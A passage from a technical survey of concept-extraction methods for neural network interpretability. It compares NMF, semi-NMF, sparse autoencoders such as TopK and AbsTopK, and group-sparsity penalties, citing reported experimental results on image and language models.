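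Participants' own impressions differed little between the methods. On ResNet50 and ImageNet, those who saw PCA concepts and those who saw NMF concepts were both 78% confident in their answers, but the PCA group was right 38% of the time and the NMF group 74%. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the activations with their reconstructions and checked whether the network still gave the same output. PCA preserved the output best. NMF was close, but the gap widened as the number of concepts grew, and k-means was worst.

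*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* provides a broader comparison without human participants. The ranking above for ResNet50 on reconstruction and stability, with NMF second on both, also held on EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2. Results for the three remaining measures are below, in the order EfficientNetV2 / ResNet50 / MobileNetV2.

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
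|---|---|---|---|
| Share of coefficients that are zero (higher is sparser) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Distance between the distributions of real and reconstructed activations (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Distance of reconstructions from the nearest real activations (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

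NMF alone has the best score in only one case, the distribution measure on EfficientNetV2. The argument for NMF is that it is never far behind the best method, whereas PCA is unstable and k-means reconstructs poorly. The strength of that argument depends on how much weight one gives each measure. The scores do not cover sparse autoencoders, so they cannot show whether NMF is better or worse, although the same work includes autoencoders in its theory and in a figure of concepts for the class "rabbit".

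### Which concepts affect the prediction

A concept that people recognise may have no influence on the classifier's output. ICE offers an exact account of that influence when the layer feeds directly into an average over positions followed by a linear output. Let z̄ⱼ be the average coefficient of atom j in an image, w the output weights for a class, b a constant and r̄ the average of the residual A − ZD over the image's positions. The class score is then

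score = z̄₁(d₁·w) + … + z̄ₖ(dₖ·w) + r̄·w + b

Each concept has a weight dⱼ·w that is the same for every image. The weight can be negative because w can have negative entries, so a concept can count against a class even though its coefficients are never negative. The term r̄·w is the part of the score not explained by the concepts.

In earlier layers the rest of the network is not linear, and no fixed weight exists. CRAFT instead measures importance by perturbing the code. It multiplies each atom's coefficient by a random number mⱼ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered code, passes them through the remaining layers and records the output Y. The importance of atom j is its total Sobol index,

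Sⱼ = E[Var(Y | all masks except mⱼ)] / Var(Y),

the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other mask is fixed. If Y were 3m₁ + m₂, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. If Y were m₁m₂, both would be about 0.57. They then add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both atoms. The index has no sign. For a linear output it is proportional to the square of zⱼ(dⱼ·w), so an atom that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it.

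To test the ranking, Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance on 100,000 images in each of five runs and measured the change in class score. The score fell faster with Sobol indices than with an older gradient-based measure. This also happened when they extracted the concepts with PCA or independent component analysis, so the improvement does not depend on non-negativity. The curves varied little between runs, which Fel and colleagues find reassuring because they acknowledge that their factorisation may not be unique. However, this reassurance is limited, because different sets of atoms could produce similar curves.

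This procedure perturbs the reconstruction ZD rather than the real activations, so anything in the residual that matters to the network cannot affect the ranking. Even a small residual can matter. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the class score is 20 times the second neuron's value. The reconstruction (10, 0) misses only 1% of the squared length, but it lowers the score from 20 to 0.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found that this happens in practice. They took images that the network ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations with reconstructions. For the class "train", the reconstructions from CRAFT preserved the correct answer in only 40% of cases. Their remedy is to add the classifier's output to the objective:

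minimise ½‖A − ZD‖² + λ KL(p‖q), with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

Here p contains the class probabilities that the network computes from the real activations, and q contains those it computes from ZD. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they diverge. λ sets the weight of this term relative to reconstruction. Lee and Seung's multiplicative rule does not apply to this objective, so FACE takes ordinary gradient steps and sets any negative entries to zero.

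The table gives the results for ResNet-34 on 10 ImageNet classes, with 25 atoms. Deletion measures how much accuracy the network loses as one removes the most important concepts, and insertion measures how quickly accuracy returns as one adds them to a blank representation. Higher scores are better for both.

| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
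| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

The method with the lowest reconstruction error changes the predictions most, although the errors of ICE and CRAFT may not be fully comparable because the two methods prepare their matrices differently. FACE has the lowest KL divergence, as expected, since it minimises that quantity. Its lead over CRAFT is small here but was larger on a second network, MobileNetV2 (0.221 for FACE against 0.400 for CRAFT). The deletion scores are better evidence because FACE does not optimise them directly.

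Bhusal and colleagues also cite a guarantee, Pinsker's inequality, by which the absolute differences between p and q sum to at most √(2 KL(p‖q)). The guarantee is loose, because at the average divergence of 0.220 the limit is 0.66, which means that up to a third of the probability could move from some classes to others. The method also needs tuning, as the best λ was around 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and 10⁵ for a set of celebrity faces with four classes. Deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet improved sharply between 5 and 25 atoms and then levelled off. This is a practical reason to stop near 25, although it shows only that 25 atoms are enough to preserve the prediction.

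### What people learn from the concepts

Participants in the ICE study matched images to concepts, which tests whether a concept is recognisable but gives little evidence of whether the network uses it. Fel and colleagues tested the network's use of concepts more directly. Their participants studied images together with the network's prediction and an explanation, then predicted the network's answer on new images without any explanation. An explanation that describes something the network ignores should not help with this task.

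The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions. The heatmap methods mark which pixels matter without saying what they depict.

| Task | No explanation | Best heatmap method | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 62 | 82 | 71 | 94 |
| Leaves, hard for non-experts | 75 | 85 | 79 | 86 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60 | 60 | 47 | 52 |

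CRAFT helped a great deal on the first task and was about as good as the best heatmaps on the second. On the third, the fox task, people did worse with its explanations than with none. That task was meant to cover complicated failures of the classifier, where an explanation would be most useful. CRAFT also differs from ACE in its crops, importance measure and heatmaps, so its advantage over ACE does not isolate the effect of using NMF instead of clustering. When participants saw only the concepts, without the heatmaps, their score on the husky task fell to 85%, still well above ACE's.

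The concept that people find most intuitive can also differ from the one that best reflects the network's behaviour. For photographs that a network classified as "rabbit", CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur highest. Bhusal and colleagues argue that the head is more intuitive but the fur is more faithful, because FACE preserves the network's predictions better. This inference is reasonable, but they did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts, so their results do not show whether the more faithful concepts are less clear.

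### Text classifiers

Most text classifiers are transformers, whose internal activations can be negative, so NMF cannot be applied to them directly. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adds a ReLU to the small network that turns a transformer's output into a class, fine-tunes the whole model, and applies NMF to the non-negative activations after the ReLU. The rows of A are sentences or whole reviews instead of image crops, and the importance measure is the Sobol index from CRAFT. To find the words behind a concept, the method deletes each word in turn, codes the shortened text again and records how far the concept's coefficient drops.

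Jourdan and colleagues tested their method, COCKATIEL, on a version of the language model RoBERTa that they had trained to predict whether a beer review's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. They checked whether any atoms corresponded to appearance, aroma, palate or taste, which human annotators had marked in 994 reviews but which the model had never seen as labels. With 20 atoms, COCKATIEL's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47%. The best earlier method, ConRAT, which builds concepts into a model during training, reached 41%. ConRAT had slightly higher precision (44% against 41%), but COCKATIEL found far more of the marked text (58% recall against 40%).

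These scores are somewhat inflated because, for each aspect, Jourdan and colleagues searched the annotated reviews for the best-matching atom and reported its score on the same reviews. The scores show that the factorisation contains atoms resembling the four aspects, but not that the model relies on them. A user without annotations would also still have to work out which atoms these are. To test whether the model relies on the concepts, they used film reviews and removed concepts in order of importance, which affected the predictions more than removing them in random order. They did not test whether the concepts help people predict the model's answers.

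The added ReLU also limits what the method can explain. It lets NMF factorise only one layer, close to the output, in a model that the researcher has fine-tuned for the purpose. The layers inside the transformer do most of the computation, but plain NMF cannot factorise their activations because some of the values are negative.

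## Activations and concepts that take negative values

Transformer activations can be negative because each layer adds its output, which can have entries of either sign, to a running total called the residual stream. This rules out plain NMF, but a non-negative code can still rebuild negative activations if the atoms may contain negative entries. For example, the atom (1, −1) with a coefficient of 2 gives the activation (2, −2). Whether the code should also take negative values depends on whether a concept can be present in a negative amount, and researchers disagree about that.

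### Semi-NMF

One can make signed data non-negative by giving each neuron one column for its positive values and another for its negative ones, as Hoyer did with image contrast. Semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan described in 2010, leaves the data alone and drops the constraint on the dictionary instead. It minimises ‖A − ZD‖² subject to Z ≥ 0, while the entries of D can have either sign. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to language models with two alternating updates:

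D ← (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA

zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ · √( ([ADᵀ]₊ + Z[DDᵀ]₋)ᵢⱼ / ([ADᵀ]₋ + Z[DDᵀ]₊)ᵢⱼ )

Here [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and sets the rest to 0, and [X]₋ does the same for −X. The first line is ordinary least squares, which gives the best dictionary for the current code (in practice with a small constant added to keep the inverse stable). The second line adapts Lee and Seung's rule by moving every negative term to the other side of the fraction, because the ratio has to stay non-negative. If A and D contain no negative entries, the second line uses the square root of Lee and Seung's fraction.

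If the only atom is (1, −1) and its coefficient starts at 1, successive updates for the activation (2, −2) raise the coefficient to 1.41, then to 1.68, and on towards 2. For the activation (−2, 2), the coefficient drops to 0 in one step, because the activation points in the opposite direction to the atom and the numerator of the update is therefore zero.

Allowing negative entries in the dictionary gives up two of the advantages of NMF. Contributions can cancel again, so a silent neuron no longer rules anything out. The factorisation also becomes harder to identify, because the atoms no longer have to stay inside the orthant and can spread further apart without any loss of fit. The inputs (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have only one exact NMF with two atoms, but semi-NMF also accepts the pair on the right:

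| Activations | Code with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Code with atoms (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2.67, 1.33) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

The code on the right has no zeros. In the first input, the second neuron's activation is zero only because contributions of −1.33 and 1.33 cancel. Making the code non-negative therefore does not guarantee that it is sparse or that contributions do not cancel, and people who use semi-NMF usually add another constraint to recover these properties.

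### Semi-NMF on an image-captioning model

Parekh and colleagues used semi-NMF to obtain the 20-atom dictionaries described at the start, because the residual stream of their captioning model takes both signs. They put the extra constraint on the code:

minimise ‖A − ZD‖² + λ Σ zᵢⱼ, with Z ≥ 0 and every atom of length at most 1

The limit on the atoms' length stops the method from shrinking the coefficients and stretching the atoms until the penalty vanishes. With this limit, the penalty also discourages cancellation. When scaled to length 1, the spread-out atoms in the table above need coefficients that add up to 11.2, compared with 5 for the other pair.

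For the word "dog", the dictionary included atoms for black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, dogs running or playing, and dogs pictured with cats. Another atom separated hot dogs from the animal. To test the dictionaries on new images, Parekh and colleagues took the strongest atom for each image and listed the words it makes most probable. They scored how well those words matched the image using CLIPScore, the similarity that a separate vision-and-language model assigns to an image and a text. One baseline, which used no factorisation, took the longest activation vectors as atoms and matched each new image to the nearest.

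| Word | Random words | Longest activations as atoms | Semi-NMF | Human captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.519 | 0.546 | 0.610 | 0.783 |
| Bus | 0.507 | 0.667 | 0.634 | 0.736 |
| Train | 0.496 | 0.642 | 0.646 | 0.727 |
| Cat | 0.539 | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.798 |

Semi-NMF did better than this baseline for dogs and cats, worse for buses and about the same for trains. Its clearer advantage was that its atoms were more varied. On average, two semi-NMF atoms for the same word shared 9 to 18% of their associated words, compared with 37 to 62% for the baseline and 37 to 50% for k-means.

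PCA had almost no overlap (under 2%) but matched new images clearly worse. The scoring procedure may have put PCA at a disadvantage. The procedure picks the atom whose coefficient is largest in absolute value, then describes that atom by the words at its positive end. This suits semi-NMF, whose coefficients are never negative, but a PCA coefficient can be strongly negative, and the image then gets the words for the opposite end of the direction.

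### Groups of neurons in language models

Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to the activations of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each transformer layer that has individual neurons. The MLP multiplies each neuron's output vector by that neuron's activation and adds the sum of the results to the residual stream. An atom in the space of MLP activations is therefore a weighted group of neurons, and multiplying it by the matrix of output vectors gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream does not link its features to particular neurons in this way.

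The extra constraint applies to the dictionary. At every training step, a winner-take-all operation keeps the 1% of entries in each atom with the largest absolute values (5% for GPT-2, which has fewer neurons) and sets the rest to zero. In NMF, zeros in the dictionary come from the data and the non-negativity constraint. Here the experimenter fixes the number of zeros in advance, so the small number of neurons in each atom is not a finding about the model.

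The training data were small, with ten sentences for each of 20 concepts, all written by a language model. Shafran and colleagues extracted 100, 200, 300 or 400 atoms from layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. To test whether an atom detects a concept, they had a language model describe the inputs with the highest coefficients, then write five new sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence they took the highest cosine similarity between the atom and any token's activations. The score is

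log(average for matching sentences / average for neutral sentences)

so 0 means no difference. More than 75% of the atoms scored above 0 in most layers. With 100 atoms on Llama, the mean ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last, with 0.81 in layer 12. If the logarithm is natural, these means correspond to ratios of about 20, 1.6 and 2.2. More atoms usually gave higher scores, but in layer 12 of Gemma they gave lower ones, perhaps because there were more atoms than concepts to find.

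These scores were similar to or better than those of large public autoencoders, and better than those of autoencoders that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences with 100 atoms. They report that the small autoencoders were hard to train and tended to produce atoms that were either dense or never activated, so the second comparison mainly shows that semi-NMF works better with little data. The score depends on an atom's direction, not its coefficient, so it does not test whether the code should be non-negative.

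To test steering, they amplified an atom at seven strengths while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the concept. At every layer, semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of autoencoder. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that takes the average activation over sentences with a concept and subtracts the average over sentences without it. The effects were modest in absolute terms, with the combined score for concept and fluency peaking at 0.45 out of 2 on Llama.

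Shafran and colleagues steered with each atom and with its negative, and kept the best of all the results, because a group of neurons may respond to a concept and then suppress it in the output. In later layers, the description of an atom drew on the words it makes least probable as well as the most probable ones. The experiment shows that these directions influence a concept, but it gives little support to the idea that the positive side of each atom is the concept, because an atom could succeed by being subtracted.

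Winner-take-all seemed to help steering. Keeping 1% of the entries gave higher mean scores than keeping 10% at all five layers tested in Llama, for example 0.45 against 0.34 in layer 23. For detection, keeping 10% was slightly better in four of six layers, although all these differences are small compared with the variation between atoms. Three ways of choosing the starting values produced similar scores. This suggests that quality does not depend heavily on the starting values, but it does not show that the factorisation is unique, because different atoms can score equally well.

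A further experiment on the days of the week showed both addition and suppression. The atoms for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each also had its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the logits (the scores that determine each word's probability) of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Tuesday raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 and lowered the other days by 2.2 to 3.3. The network seems to select a day partly by suppressing the others. A non-negative code can represent this suppression because the atoms themselves contain the negative effects, but the claim that concepts only add, taken literally, does not account for it.

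Neuron sharing also extends to broader categories. Factorising the dictionary itself with fewer atoms gives general atoms built from specific ones. In Llama, 46% of the words the specific atoms promoted most were also among the top 50 promoted by their general atom, compared with 5% for random pairings. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

### How sparse autoencoders came to have non-negative codes

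Like semi-NMF, most sparse autoencoders allow negative entries in their atoms but not negative coefficients. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) showed that requiring non-negative coefficients is a separate choice from requiring sparse ones, by deriving the usual encoders from penalties.

Suppose the dictionary D is fixed and we want the code z of an activation a that minimises ½‖a − zD‖² + λR(z), where R is a penalty. Proximal gradient descent, a standard algorithm for such problems, alternates between a gradient step on the reconstruction error and a step that accounts for the penalty. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the gradient step gives u = aDᵀ, the overlap of the activation with each atom. The other step replaces u with the z that minimises

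½‖z − u‖² + λR(z)

An autoencoder stops after this single round and replaces Dᵀ with trained weights and a trained bias. Its activation function is the solution to the last problem. For the common penalties, that problem can be solved one coefficient at a time.

- If R is the sum of the coefficients and none may be negative, the derivative z − u + λ is zero at z = u − λ. The solution is max(u − λ, 0), a ReLU with a shifted threshold.
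- If R counts the non-zero coefficients and none may be negative, keeping u costs λ and replacing it with 0 costs u²/2. The solution keeps u if it is at least √(2λ) and otherwise returns 0, which is JumpReLU.
- If at most m coefficients may be non-zero and none may be negative, the solution keeps the m largest positive entries of u, which is TopK.

Each penalty also has a version that allows negative coefficients. For u = (3, −4, 1.5, 0.5), with λ = 1 and m = 2, the results are:

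| Penalty | Negative values forbidden | Negative values allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | ReLU: (2, 0, 0.5, 0) | (2, −3, 0.5, 0) |
| Number of non-zero coefficients | JumpReLU: (3, 0, 1.5, 0) | (3, −4, 1.5, 0) |
| At most m non-zero coefficients | TopK: (3, 0, 1.5, 0) | AbsTopK: (3, −4, 0, 0) |

The second entry of u has the largest magnitude, but all three standard encoders discard it. TopK would usually discard it even without an explicit non-negativity constraint, because a dictionary with thousands of atoms almost always has at least m positive overlaps.

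The derivation explains the form of the encoder, but one step does not solve the original problem. For the atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (1, 0), the best non-negative code was (0.8, 0). A single step with no penalty gives (0.8, 0.6), because it computes each atom's coefficient separately, ignoring the overlap between the atoms. Training can partly correct this, for example by learning a bias of −0.6 on the second atom, which would set its coefficient to zero here.

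### One signed atom or two opposed ones

Zhu and colleagues object to non-negative codes because many concepts seem to have two poles. Suppose a network represents gender along a single direction h, with 2h for one input and −3h for another. A signed code can represent both with one atom, h, and coefficients 2 and −3, while a non-negative code needs two atoms, h and −h, with codes (2, 0) and (0, 3). Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but the non-negative code uses two dictionary entries for one concept and doesn't indicate that they belong together. Someone who finds and removes only one of them will leave half of the concept in place.

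Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the m coefficients with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. In their example, one atom has positive coefficients on "man" and negative ones on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK autoencoders on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. They also ran six tasks from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Of the 48 comparisons on these tasks, AbsTopK came first in 40, tied in one and lost to at least one of the others in seven, although they write that it won on all six tasks.

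AbsTopK scored highest in every comparison on two tasks that involve removing atoms. In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Removing the atoms for gender should make it rely on profession instead. The average score over the eight layers was 0.25 for AbsTopK, 0.21 for JumpReLU and 0.19 for TopK. This fits the argument about opposed atoms, since setting one signed coefficient to zero removes both poles. In targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing one concept leaves others intact, the averages were 0.32 for AbsTopK, 0.28 for JumpReLU and 0.26 for TopK.

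Zhu and colleagues also steered the two larger models towards safer answers and measured the effect on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In layer 18 of Qwen, AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered the MMLU score from 77.3 to 75.9. With TopK, the safety score was 78.2 and the MMLU score 75.2. Difference-in-means, a supervised method, had a higher safety score than AbsTopK in three of the four layers tested, by 1 point or less. Across the four layers, AbsTopK's MMLU score was equal to that of difference-in-means or up to 0.3 points higher. Roughly equalling a supervised method is a good result for AbsTopK because it needs no labelled examples to learn its atoms.

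None of this shows how many atoms have two meaningful poles. A network can place unrelated features in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of a neuron that outputs the first feature minus the second. A signed atom would then combine two unrelated concepts, but it would still save space and lower the reconstruction error just as a male–female atom does. Better reconstruction alone is therefore weak evidence that concepts come in opposed pairs.

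### A comparison with the opposite result

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) repeated the comparison of TopK and AbsTopK, training both the same way. Each autoencoder had 4,096 atoms, of which 40 could be active at once. They used activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, as well as two artificial data sets they generated from known dictionaries, one with random atoms and one with clustered atoms that overlap more.

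| Data | Error with TopK | Error with AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random atoms | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Artificial, clustered atoms | 0.357 | 0.303 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 |

AbsTopK did better than TopK on the artificial data, where the true coefficients were positive and negative equally often. TopK would have needed two atoms for each of the 4,096 true directions, but it had only half that many. On the real activations, AbsTopK was worse than TopK by 7% on Pythia-160M and 8% on DINOv2.

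The result does not establish that real concepts are mostly one-sided. AbsTopK permits every code that TopK permits, so its error could not be higher with the best possible dictionary and encoder. The difference must come from how well training finds a good solution. One possible reason is that signed atoms are harder to keep inactive with a one-step encoder. In TopK, a negative bias can push an unwanted atom's coefficient below zero, where it has no effect, but in AbsTopK the same bias could make the coefficient negative enough to activate the atom.

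Another of their models supports this explanation. It combined AbsTopK with an encoder that runs five steps instead of one and a penalty on overlapping atoms. Its error was 0.148 on Pythia-160M and 0.191 on DINOv2, lower than TopK's on both. However, Nelson and colleagues did not give TopK the same encoder, so the improvement may have nothing to do with signs.

Nelson and colleagues also found the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues had reported on tasks that involve removing atoms. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored higher than AbsTopK on both spurious correlation removal (0.381 against 0.330) and targeted probe perturbation (0.043 against 0.031). Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the disagreement about reconstruction, but the set-ups also differed in other ways. Zhu and colleagues used 16 atoms per dimension, while Nelson and colleagues used about five. In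 their main configuration, Zhu and colleagues also allowed roughly a tenth as many active atoms as there were dimensions, about twice the proportion in Nelson and colleagues' set-up. Until someone varies these settings one at a time, the evidence does not favour either convention in general.

### "Absent" and "opposite"

Nelson and colleagues suggest that spurious correlation removal may favour TopK because the task sets coefficients to zero, and in a non-negative code zero clearly means that the concept is absent. In a signed code, zero is also the midpoint between two poles, so a coefficient of zero on a male–female atom could mean that a sentence mentions nobody or that it mentions both a man and a woman.

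Whether this matters depends on how the network represents the poles. If "man" is (1, 0) and "woman" is (−1, 0), a sentence with both gives (0, 0), the same as a sentence with neither. The activation no longer contains the distinction, so no code can restore it, and the opposed atoms of a non-negative code have no advantage. Suppose instead that both words share a component, for example because both refer to a person:

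| Sentence mentions | Activation | Non-negative code, atoms (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | Signed code, atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| A woman | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Both | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The non-negative code has an atom for men and an atom for women, and it separates "both" from "neither" directly. The signed code has an atom for gender and an atom for people. It contains the same information, but its gender coefficient is zero in the last two rows, so a reader needs the people atom to tell them apart. The cosine between two apparently opposite atoms shows whether one signed atom can replace them. It can if the cosine is close to −1, but merging them would lose information if the cosine is well above −1, as in this table.

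Non-negative coefficients suit concepts that are either absent or present to some degree. For example, autoencoders have found atoms for the Golden Gate Bridge and for Hebrew script, and neither can be present in a negative amount. Non-negative coefficients also suit categories with more than two members. The days of the week, for instance, have no opposites, so a single axis cannot represent them.

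Signed coefficients suit a scale with a neutral midpoint and poles that exclude each other, such as positive and negative sentiment. One could avoid negative numbers by measuring from one end of the scale, as kelvin does for temperature, but neutral inputs would then have large coefficients and the code would no longer be sparse. Signs can also be useful within a block of atoms, because the coefficients there act as coordinates.

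A dictionary can mix signed and non-negative atoms. AbsTopK allows negative coefficients without requiring them, so an atom for Hebrew script could never take negative coefficients while an atom for sentiment took both signs. Interpreting an atom that takes both signs requires examining the inputs with the most negative coefficients separately from those with the most positive ones. If the two groups are opposites, the sign is meaningful, but if they are unrelated, the atom contains two concepts and should be split.

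## Group sparsity and concepts that need several directions

So far, each atom has had one coefficient per input, which measures how much of a concept is present. Some concepts also vary in kind, such as the day of the week. The days repeat in a cycle, so they cannot be arranged along a line with every day next to both of its neighbours. They can be arranged this way on a circle, but a circle requires two dimensions. Group sparsity is designed for such concepts, giving each one a block of several atoms and limiting the number of active blocks rather than the number of active atoms.

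### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features of this kind in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They first needed a definition, because one can place any two features side by side and call the pair two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides them into two parts in one of these ways:

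- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that on some share of the inputs one part is exactly zero, and these inputs do not overlap with the rest. Dog breeds with one direction each are an example.

A continuous circle is irreducible because its coordinates cos θ and sin θ depend on each other (if the first is 1, the second must be 0) and no straight line contains more than two of its points. Real activations never satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how reducible they are. One score is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and the other is the largest share of points that a narrow band around a line can contain.

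To find candidates, they grouped the atoms of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, they noticed clusters in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. A combination of the two scores ranked these three clusters 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

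A circle in a model's activations may play no part in its computation. GPT-2 has one for weekdays, yet it correctly completed only 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 and Llama 3 8B 29, so Engels and colleagues ran their causal test on these two models. They fitted a map from the activation at the day's token to a circle, moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation did. When they tried other positions in the plane, Mistral's answer appeared to depend on the angle.

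They also repeated the test with the plane from the autoencoder's cluster, which they had found without using the task. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average logit difference was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the plane fitted to the task (lower values mean a stronger shift). At layer 6, the layer-8 autoencoder plane gave −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect (0.03).

These results are good evidence that the plane encodes the day of the week. It is less clear whether the week is a single irreducible feature. Seven equally common days are seven points, and a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the distribution, so under the strict definition they form a mixture. Mistral's activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" are evidence against a mixture, because they lie between the days, in this case closer to Sunday. Engels and colleagues found few other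 interpretable examples and could not tell whether few exist or their method had missed them.

### How ordinary sparsity cuts the circle

Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and so on. Two atoms along the axes can rebuild all seven days if their coefficients can be negative, but every day except Monday needs both atoms. With seven atoms, one for each day, every day needs only one. A penalty on the number of active coefficients therefore favours seven atoms over two.

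Each of the seven atoms is easy to interpret, and someone who wants to detect Tuesdays may prefer them. But the code no longer shows that the atoms belong together or that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. If the network adds days by moving around the circle, separate atoms hide the quantity it uses.

The number of atoms grows quickly for a feature that varies continuously. With one active atom and non-negative coefficients, covering the whole circle to within 10% of its radius takes 32 evenly spaced atoms, and covering it to within 1% takes 315. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general lower bound. If a feature of length t fills part of a d-dimensional subspace and only m < d atoms may be active, reaching error ε takes at least

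C (t/ε)^((d − m)/m)

atoms, where C does not depend on ε. For one active atom, halving the error doubles this bound for a circle and quadruples it for a sphere. Once d atoms may be active, d of them are enough.

An ℓ1 penalty also encourages splitting, even though it does not limit the number of active atoms. For the activation (3, 4), with atoms along the two axes and a penalty weight of λ = 1, the best code subtracts 1 from each coefficient, giving (2, 3) and leaving a residual of (1, 1). A new atom along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), has an overlap of 1.41 with this residual, which exceeds the penalty of 1 per unit of coefficient, so using a little of the new atom lowers the objective. Dalili and Mahdavi used this argument to prove that adding such an atom to a complete basis lowers the average objective when the feature is spread evenly over a sphere and λ is small enough. The proof assumes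 the best possible code for every input and does not cover TopK.

They also examined an ordinary sparse autoencoder for Mistral 7B, selecting 77 of its atoms based on their responses to the names of months. The 12 atoms that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the total activation of the 77.

### Group norms and the group lasso

To state a group penalty, divide the code of one input into G blocks, z = (z₁, …, z_G), each containing b coefficients. From here on, z_g is a vector, and D_g contains the b atoms that belong to it, so block g contributes z_gD_g to the reconstruction. Two penalties compare blocks by their lengths:

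‖z‖₂,₀ = number of blocks with ‖z_g‖ > 0

‖z‖₂,₁ = ‖z₁‖ + … + ‖z_G‖

The first subscript refers to the Euclidean length within a block, and the second to how the penalty combines the blocks. For the whole matrix, ‖Z‖₂,₀ and ‖Z‖₂,₁ are the sums of these values over all inputs. If a code has the blocks (3, 4), (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.3), then ‖z‖₂,₀ = 2 and ‖z‖₂,₁ = 5 + 0 + 0.67 = 5.67. Counting individual nonzero coefficients would give 4, and adding their absolute values would give 7.9.

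Minimising the count is NP-hard in general, whereas the second penalty, which statisticians call the group lasso, is convex. Bakin proposed it in 1999, and Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, developed it for regressions in which several columns of data represent one factor. For example, a categorical variable with four levels takes three columns, and it makes little sense to keep one and drop the others. Yuan and Lin argued that the ordinary lasso often selects more factors than necessary because it judges each column separately, and that its choice of factors can change when the same factor is represented by a different set of columns.

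Their version multiplies each block's length by the square root of its size. Without such a weight, large blocks would have an advantage, because the length of a block of pure noise grows with its number of coefficients. The weights make no difference when all blocks are the same size.

### The block soft-threshold

The group lasso has a simple solution when all the atoms are orthonormal. Let u be the overlaps of the activation with the atoms of one block. The best coefficients minimise

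½‖z − u‖² + λ‖z‖

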